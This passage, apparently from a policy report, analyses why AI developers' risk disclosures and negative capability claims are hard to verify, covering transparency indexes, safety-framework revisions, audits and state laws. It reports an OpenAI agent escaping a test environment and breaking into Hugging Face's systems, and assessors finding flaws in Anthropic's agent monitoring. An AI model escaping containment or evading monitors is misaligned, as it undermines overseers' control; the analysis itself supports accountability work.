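A fine and a loss of reputation fall on the same company, so the profits it loses cannot help pay the fine. The seller with a discount factor of 0.7 loses future profits worth 93 if buyers catch it lying, and must pay the fine of 107 out of other assets. If it has only 50, it can lose at most 143, and the chance of detection has to rise from 5 to 7 percent to keep it honest. In Karpoff and colleagues' sample, 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange during the enforcement period. The authorities reduced the largest fine, $2.28 billion for the telecommunications company WorldCom, to $750 million.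 Requiring a seller to deposit the money before it makes a claim would help ensure that the fine is paid, though some honest sellers could not afford the deposit.

A race between companies can weaken both sanctions. A developer that expects the market to have a winner within a few years has little use for trust after that, so its discount factor is low. It may also gain more from a false claim, because being first is worth more. If the gain rises from 10 to 30, deterring even the seller with a discount factor of 0.9 takes a fine of 240 in addition to its concern for its reputation. If customers fear falling behind their own competitors, they will put up with more lies, like the buyers in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model who are afraid of missing a good product.

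Fines also deter less in a race, because companies pay them late. The average enforcement period in Karpoff and colleagues' study was more than 50 months. If the seller with a discount factor of 0.7 pays its fine four years after the lie, the fine has to be about 444 to deter as much as an immediate fine of 107. Faster enforcement may therefore deter more than a larger maximum fine, especially if the company might not survive long enough to pay.

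### Does reputation also reward vagueness?

The risk of losing trust over a false statement affects a seller's wording much as the risk of a fine does. In the earlier example, a seller's test put its heater's quality at 60 with an error of 10, and a fine of 100 led it to promise a quality of at least 43. If a broken promise would instead cost it 360 in future profits, it would promise only 37. Buyers who know how much the seller would lose can correct for this caution.

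Receivers may find it harder to correct for a sender who wants to look competent or unbiased. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that advisers recommend taking fewer risks when visible failures would damage their reputation. It also describes a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser holds back extreme but true statements to avoid looking biased. For the same reason, an AI evaluator who believes a model is safe might hesitate to say so plainly. According to *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a common finding is that senders who want to look expert slant their reports toward what the receiver already believes. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) examines how the same concern can lead experts to give blanket recommendations instead of explaining when a different choice would be better.

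A sender can't demonstrate skill with statements that anyone could safely make. Suppose skilled evaluators get an exact estimate right 80 percent of the time and unskilled ones 20 percent, while vague statements always turn out true. Clients hire only evaluators they think are at least 75 percent likely to be skilled. A newcomer they consider 50 percent likely to be skilled gets no work by being vague. One correct exact estimate raises that figure to 80 percent, which is enough to be hired, so the newcomer does better by being exact.

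An evaluator whom clients already consider 90 percent likely to be skilled has the opposite incentive. A correct estimate would raise that figure to 97 percent and bring no extra work, while a wrong one would lower it to 69 percent and drive its clients away. The evaluator does better by being vague, provided clients don't take vagueness as a sign of poor skill. If other established evaluators are vague too, clients have little reason to draw that conclusion.

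## AI risk assessments that outsiders cannot check

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, usually assess whether a powerful model could contribute to a catastrophe before they release it. Capability tests measure whether the model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure how well filters and monitoring prevent such uses. The developer then judges the results against thresholds in its own safety framework, a public document that also sets out what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold.

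*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need to know whether the conclusion of an AI risk assessment is right. Few of them can check it, which would hardly matter if the unraveling argument applied. Whether it applies depends on whether its six premises hold.

### Which tests did the developer run?

The first premise is that outsiders know the developer has evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items they could disclose about their flagship models. Twelve published results of capability evaluations. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although more than half of the items were new.

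A company that did not meet the item on risk evaluation may have run no tests, hidden the results or published them late. Developers with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for developers that ran no tests, as in Dye's model. California now requires risk assessment summaries from large developers, but these can still leave out individual tests.

Outsiders know even less about models that a developer uses only internally. Unlike buyers in the heater market, they may not know that the product exists. When a company releases a model, users find problems and complain, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal use produces no such signals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate their own research.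 California and the European Union require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what developers should disclose.

Information that a company withholds sometimes reaches the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Such reports can make a company's silence more suspicious, but outsiders still can't tell from employees' fears which tests the company ran or what the results were.

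### What disclosure costs

The second premise is that disclosure has no drawbacks, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe several. Figures on computing power can reveal a company's research strategy, or a large training run long before the model comes out. Details of safeguards can help people or a misaligned model evade them. Evidence that AI systems work with little supervision can attract regulators' attention.

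These costs are probably higher for unsafe models. A developer whose model can't help with weapons can publish its tests without much risk, while a detailed account of what a dangerous model did could help an attacker. Suppose disclosure costs nothing for the safest model and the cost rises steadily to 20 for the least safe. The average cost is 10, but because the cost is highest for the developers with the least to gain from disclosing, those below about 29 stay silent, compared with those below 20 if every developer faced a cost of 10.

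Companies also have a respectable reason to withhold details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish its evaluations and risk classifications while limiting information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the company used them to withhold a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one.

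Some companies may overstate the risks of disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Wan and colleagues take this wide range as evidence that disclosure depends largely on each company's choice. But IBM's score is weak evidence of what the leading developers could publish. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and a small model is less likely to have dangerous capabilities or secrets that rivals want.

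### Can anyone repeat the tests?

A developer may be unable to prove its model safe even if it wants to. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation. No company published these for its safeguard tests, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked.

A figure that nobody can reproduce may also be hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes reports that call a model's score "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which may make it look much less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards.

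Outsiders can run their own tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the developers' documents may be of little help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, the standard document describing a model, and about three quarters of the 500 had fields about safety. Many of the entries were general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it.

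Even if the tests were reproducible, outsiders could not verify the whole assessment, because there is no accepted method for getting from a test score to a conclusion about how likely a catastrophe is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what it is. Two developers with identical results could therefore reach different conclusions, and nobody could prove either wrong. Even when a test result is a verifiable message, the conclusion that the risk is acceptable is closer to cheap talk.

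### Safer or more capable?

Heater sellers all want to look good to buyers and know what buyers prefer, but an AI developer has several audiences that may want different things. Proof that a model can break into networks may alarm a regulator and impress an investor. The company in Bond and Zeng's analysis doesn't know which kind of investor it will face, whereas the AI developer faces regulators and investors at once. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell products, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

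In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding opens with this episode and asks why a laboratory would publish a warning that might spur a rival.

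In Ding's numerical example, one evaluation in five produces verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Of the laboratories with such evidence, 70 percent have made a major research advance, compared with 10 percent of the others. A laboratory with evidence can publish it as a warning or stay silent, but one without evidence can only stay silent. Publishing costs between 0 and 12, for work such as validating the finding and removing sensitive details.

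A warning proves that the danger is real but gives no direct evidence of the laboratory's research progress. Defenders respond by patching software, which lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points. The rival decides whether to speed up its research, which raises that chance by 4 points if the danger is real. After a warning, speeding up lowers the rival's payoff by 6 but adds 10 if the laboratory is advanced, so the rival does it only if it is at least 60 percent sure of that. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while any other laboratory loses 1.

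Suppose publishing a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory. If the rival never sped up in response, advanced and other laboratories alike would warn whenever the cost was below 4. The rival would then be 70 percent sure that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, and would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when the cost was below 1, and others only when it was below 3. The rival would then be only 44 percent sure, which is too little to justify speeding up.

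In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of their dangerous findings and other laboratories publish 28 percent, which leaves the rival exactly 60 percent sure that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory. Unraveling fails here because advanced laboratories would lose the most if the rival recognized them.

The value of 4 includes a subsidy of 3.25, and the rest is the laboratory's own benefit from a lower accident risk. The table gives the results for other subsidies.

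| Subsidy for a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Warnings that make the rival speed up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.73 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.20 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

*The second and third columns count only laboratories with evidence of danger. The last column compares accident risk with a world without warnings.*

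A larger subsidy brings more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. If the rival's behavior didn't change, the subsidy would lead so many advanced laboratories to publish warnings that the rival would be more than 60 percent sure a warning came from an advanced laboratory. The rival therefore speeds up more often, which deters some of these laboratories and keeps its confidence at 60 percent until it speeds up after every warning. A regulator that looked only at how many warnings laboratories published and how advanced those laboratories were would miss the faster race.

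Without a subsidy, warnings always reduce accident risk in this model. An accident would also hurt the laboratory, and its only reward for warning is a lower chance of one, so it won't pay for a warning that raises that chance. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory gains something else from warning, such as publicity, so the result may not cover an announcement that doubles as marketing.

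Ding's result also depends on the rival being able to catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to reveal it. Real announcements often include benchmark scores, which reveal progress directly. Ding also acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that laboratories respond to news of each other's progress in OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

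### Do readers notice what is missing?

Unraveling also requires skeptical receivers, and they can't be skeptical about an omission they haven't noticed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how easily readers could notice changes to safety frameworks. These changes matter because a conclusion that a model is below the threshold means less if the developer has loosened it.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, strength or trigger, then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

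The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 64 percent of these changes by that standard. For about half of the unidentified changes, the account mentioned the type of commitment involved, so 30 percent of all material changes went entirely unmentioned. Across all 12 revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers' accounts did not identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, once defined a threshold partly with the example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace. A later version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

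Most of the old versions are still available, so a reader could find these changes by comparing the texts. An incomplete account of the changes therefore misleads mainly readers who don't compare them, just as a vague range misleads only naive buyers. The changes are harder to find when a developer replaces a file without changing its version label, which Zhu found nine times.

One weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human coder. An AI model helped with the initial coding, and other models rechecked it. The coders disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 30 percent figure is probably more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, because the people who write such accounts may be more enthusiastic about the commitments they added.

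In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people use incomplete information about AI quality. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images that might show cancer, loan applications, and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own.

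Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. All the good systems had a high accuracy rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, because the label did not reveal poor training data. The table gives the chance, implied by the design, that a randomly chosen system was right. It also gives the effect of labels on earnings over ten decisions, each worth 30 coins if correct.

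| Bad systems out of ten | Any system right | Highly rated system right | Effect of labels on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | +36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | +24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | +8 coins, not significant |

Labels helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. When nine of the systems were bad, participants delegated about a third of their decisions whether they saw accuracy labels or no labels, although even a highly rated system was usually wrong. Those who saw labels apparently did not account for how many bad systems had the same label.

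Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but had full information, so they could always identify the good one. They delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned. A developer may therefore gain less from proving its model is good than the theory predicts, and so have less reason to disclose.

The experiment tested only the receivers, because the researchers assigned the labels and no seller could withhold one. Participants also learned after every decision whether it was right. Readers of a catastrophic risk assessment get no such feedback, so they will probably make larger errors than the participants did, unless they are experts.

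### Confidential channels and reporting templates

The proposed repairs change different premises. A confidential channel reduces the cost of disclosure by keeping information from rivals. In Ding's example with the subsidy of 3.25, suppose the laboratory can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. A confidential report lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4.

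An advanced laboratory then gives up only 0.25 by avoiding publicity, so it publishes only if the chance that the rival speeds up is at most one in twelve. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent. Advanced laboratories report 31 percent of their dangerous findings, with a third of those reports made in confidence, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

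These figures rest on the assumption that nothing leaks. Customers and the public learn nothing from a confidential report. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will object to what it reads, so a developer that fears enforcement still has a reason to say little.

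Templates make omissions easier to notice, and a blank answer to a specific question is more suspicious than a missing paragraph nobody expected. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, asks whether the developer tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published results come from the version it released. But a template can't show whether an answer is complete, and although model cards are used almost universally, their safety claims are still imprecise.

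Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a safety framework and the direction of each. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would meet this requirement. In one revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it did not identify two of them. Redlines take almost no effort to produce, but they don't show which edits matter.

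### Auditors, embedded assessors and safe harbors

Audits can make claims verifiable without making the evidence public. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts examine a developer's confidential records, systems and decisions, and publish their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

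Audits therefore still rely partly on what the developer chooses to show. The auditor may also depend on the developer for income, and a developer could look for a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want rules on payment and on moving between jobs in auditing and industry. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. Some of these researchers work for organizations that carry out such assessments.

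Embedded assessors work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they come closer to establishing which tests it ran. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The assessors couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

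The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such assessors, and Anthropic's promised to do so on a continuing basis. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and assessors would disclose whether a deletion affected their conclusions. For now, a developer can refuse to host assessors for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, as well as bad ones. If hosting became cheap and common, outsiders might take a refusal as bad news, and unraveling could begin with the decision to host.

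Safe harbors protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions, which reduces the legal risk of finding and reporting problems. Brundage and colleagues favor narrow protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. This could encourage outside testing without excusing the developer for harm its model causes. Protecting developers that report dangers is riskier. It would give them one less reason to avoid testing or stay silent, but also less reason to prevent the danger. In Ding's model, such protection rewards developers for warning, so too much of it could provoke a rival and make an accident more likely.

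## Claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

An AI developer may want to assure the public that its model can't do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or attack computer networks without human help. A developer can prove that its model can break into a network by recording a single break-in. It has no comparable way to prove a negative capability claim (a statement that the model can't do something, or that nobody found it able to), so much depends on how the developer words the claim.

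### Four wordings and what would disprove them

Suppose a developer has tested whether its model can break into a well-defended company network. It could describe the outcome in at least four ways.

| Statement | What would make it false | Who could show this |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do this." | One success by anyone | Users, attackers, victims, outside testers |
| "We found no evidence that it can." | Evidence the developer already had | Employees, auditors, authorities that can demand records |
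| "We cannot rule out that it can." | Proof, already in the developer's hands, that the model can't | Almost nobody |
| "It is below our threshold." | A result that meets the threshold as the developer defined it | Anyone with the results and a clear definition |

A claim that a model cannot do something is the easiest to disprove, because the evidence may come from someone the developer doesn't control. When an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents couldn't leave the environment, the intrusion Hugging Face detected would have disproved it.

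The statement "we found no evidence" concerns only what the developer knew at the time, so a later break-in does not disprove it. Its truth can also depend on how closely anyone looked. The letter quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A log might therefore contain a success that nobody has read about, and the statement would still be true on a narrow reading. It would also be true if the developer had avoided testing.

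The statement "We cannot rule out that the model has this capability" is literally true even if the model has already succeeded at the task 40 times. It is then a half-truth, because readers will assume that the developer doesn't know.

A claim that a model falls below a capability threshold is only as clear as the threshold's definition, which the developer writes and can revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. A reader has to know which version a claim refers to and whether the definition changed between versions.

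### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the model fails in all 300 attempts to break into the network. If its true success rate were 1 percent, it would fail every time with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A success rate of 1 percent is therefore about the highest that is compatible with the test by the usual statistical standard. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible success rate after *n* failures and no successes at about 3/*n*.

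Much lower rates can matter when many people use a model. The table shows what the same test reveals about models with different success rates. The last column assumes that, before the test, a regulator thought the model equally likely to have the stated rate or no ability.

| True success rate | Chance of failing all 300 attempts | Expected successes in a million attempts | Belief in no ability after the test |
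|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 | 57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 | 50% |

The test is good evidence against a success rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer would need about 300,000 failed attempts to make the lower rate implausible. That many attempts may be feasible in automated hacking tests, but hardly in laboratory experiments with human volunteers.

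Ten successes in a million attempts are more dangerous if the attacker can recognize them. A hacker knows at once when an attempt to break into a network works, but someone with a million sets of instructions for a biological weapon may have no safe way to find the ten that are correct. The same success rate could therefore be much less dangerous in biology than in hacking.

This arithmetic also overstates the developer's evidence, because it assumes that the test resembles real use. A failure may reflect a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time rather than a lack of ability, so tests give only a lower bound on capability. If skilled attackers would succeed ten times as often as the testers, 300 failures rule out only real success rates above about 10 percent. The bound is just as weak if the 300 attempts consist of 10 tries at each of 30 tasks and the model either always or never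 succeeds at a given task, because the test then amounts to only 30 independent attempts.

Users can also change the conditions after release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, users decide for each project which websites the model may visit. If a model fails a task without internet access, that is weak evidence that it would fail with access. A useful report of 300 failures would therefore include the tasks, the tools, the testers' skill and whether the safeguards were on.

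### Three state laws with the same exception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans false or misleading statements by AI developers, but only about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A false claim that a model can't write fraudulent emails would probably fall outside the ban.

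The ban applies to every developer that has trained a sufficiently large model, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue. If the chance of having to pay is one in ten, the expected penalty deters only lies worth less than $100,000. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a false claim that prevented a short delay could be worth more than the fine. The law doesn't define how to count violations, and a court that counted each repetition of a false claim separately could impose a much larger total.

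A large developer that claims its model is below a capability threshold could be liable in two ways if the model is actually above it. The claim would be false, though the developer can invoke the good-faith exception. The developer may also have failed to apply the safeguards that its own framework requires. That failure carries the same maximum penalty, and the exception doesn't cover it.

New York and Illinois have copied California's ban and its exception almost word for word, but neither law was in force in early December 2026.

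| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they define and assess their thresholds. California also requires a description, but not a detailed one. The extra detail could make it easier to check a developer's claim that a model is "below our threshold."

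Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* sets out the Illinois penalties and dates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to publish risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and check compliance with the whole part of the law that contains the ban on false statements. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could therefore discover that a developer's claim that "we found no evidence" was false.

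In California, employees are the people most likely to discover that a developer has falsely claimed its model lacks a dangerous capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that they can report a large developer's materially false or misleading statements about its safety framework. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the original information for five years, so the Attorney General can compare it with the public version.

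California may never learn of an event that would disprove a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

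### What customers and investors can expect

The claim "the model cannot help make a weapon" is objective, so the federal rule on prior substantiation would cover it. The Federal Trade Commission could ask the company for its evidence without showing that the model had helped make a weapon. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and the cost of better evidence. If the company mentions a particular level of proof, such as expert testing, it must have that proof.

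The Federal Trade Commission has already challenged a claim about what an AI system couldn't do. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence that its system couldn't be tricked by a photo or video. The Commission didn't have to wait for someone to trick the system before bringing the case, which IntelliVision settled.

The rule fits claims about catastrophic risk less well. A claim is deceptive only if it is likely to affect customers' choices, and a business buying a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. The Commission also can't usually fine a company for a first offense of this kind.

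In their August letter, the 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated state consumer-protection laws and demanded that it preserve its records. The letter isn't a lawsuit, and the attorneys general were concerned more with how OpenAI ran its tests than with what it had told customers. But the records they listed include internal reviews and earlier incidents, which could disprove a claim such as "we found no evidence". The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and is also seeking to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

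Investors became another audience for such claims when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for its rival SpaceX. Anthropic told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

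The State of AI argues that Anthropic's earlier talk about catastrophe carried little risk for the company and helped it stand out as safety-conscious, whereas these warnings are subject to securities law, which makes a company liable for what it tells investors. That is true, but the liability falls mainly on companies that warn too little, so a long list of warnings is weak evidence of what managers expect.

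In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by saying that something "could" happen when it already has. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question. By the same reasoning, a developer that told investors "we cannot rule out" a capability it had already seen in its model would be taking a legal risk.

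The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's registration documents isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that conflict with what investors would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

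A company that says "We believe our model cannot do this" might imply that it has run serious tests. Adding "we believe" protects a developer that tested carefully but was wrong, and gives less protection to one that hardly tested. The wording matters especially in an initial public offering, which the safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't cover.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a false claim about danger to others matters under that law only if it affects the shares' value. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

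### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or the sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

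OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this judgment. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

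An admission of danger like Altman's is ordinarily believable because it invites regulation. But customers for a coding model may welcome evidence of great technical skill, so the admission hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt the seller of a dangerous heater.

The statement about autonomy combines two of the four wordings. "Did not demonstrate" is a version of "we found no evidence", and OpenAI used it to support a claim that the model was below the threshold for the safeguards. If a user later got the model to work alone for a week, that would not prove "did not demonstrate" false. Midas argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim about the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model passed one of OpenAI's own tests for autonomy.

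The negative result is more reassuring if the proxy tests are good at detecting autonomy. Suppose half of models like this one have long-range autonomy, and the tests correctly clear 90 percent of those that lack it. If the tests detect 80 percent of the autonomous models, a model that "did not demonstrate" autonomy still has it with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent. If they detect only 20 percent, the probability rises to 47 percent, though OpenAI could truthfully use the same words in both cases.

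The ambiguity also affects what the Attorney General would have to prove. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the framework ambiguous. If a court agreed with him, the Attorney General would only have to show that OpenAI classified the model as high risk and didn't apply the safeguards, and test results on autonomy would be irrelevant. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would need evidence about the tests. A developer that writes an ambiguous threshold may therefore gain a second defense, but it risks a court choosing the stricter meaning. The Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

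### Honest doubt and strategic doubt

Developers can have good reasons to hedge. One with 300 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of 1 in 100,000, and one that lacks a direct test for autonomy has to rely on proxies. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous can use the same words to pass for one that is honestly uncertain, just as a seller with a bad test result can pass for one with no result in Dye's model.

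Suppose that 80 of 100 developers have inconclusive test results and say "we cannot rule out that our model has this capability". The other 20 know that their models have it. If 10 of those 20 admit it and the other 10 make the same statement as the 80, then 10 of the 90 developers making the statement (11 percent) are hiding what they know, and readers cannot tell from the wording which ones. If all 20 make the statement, the share rises to 20 percent.

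Internal records would show most directly whether a vague statement was strategic or reflected real uncertainty. If employees wrote before publication that the model had succeeded at a dangerous task, or put the chance that it could at 95 percent, then "we cannot rule out" was strategic. Outsiders rarely see such records without a whistleblower, an audit or a lawsuit, but they can look for weaker signs.

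A hedge is more likely to reflect real doubt if it changes when the evidence does. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies add legal warnings when their risk rises and keep them when it falls, so a phrase that appears in every report probably reflects habit or legal advice more than doubt about a particular model. It is suspicious if a developer is vague only about unwelcome results. A developer that gives exact scores for coding and only an adjective for weapons tests may have a security reason, but the reader should ask for it. It is also suspicious if the developer didn't run a cheap test that could have settled the question.

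Comparing a developer's statements to different audiences may also help. A developer that tells customers a risk is low and investors that it could be catastrophic isn't necessarily contradicting itself, since a small chance of disaster fits both descriptions. But if both statements concern the same capability and rest on the same evidence, and the developer tells only one audience how likely the harm is, that would suggest it chose its wording to suit the audience.

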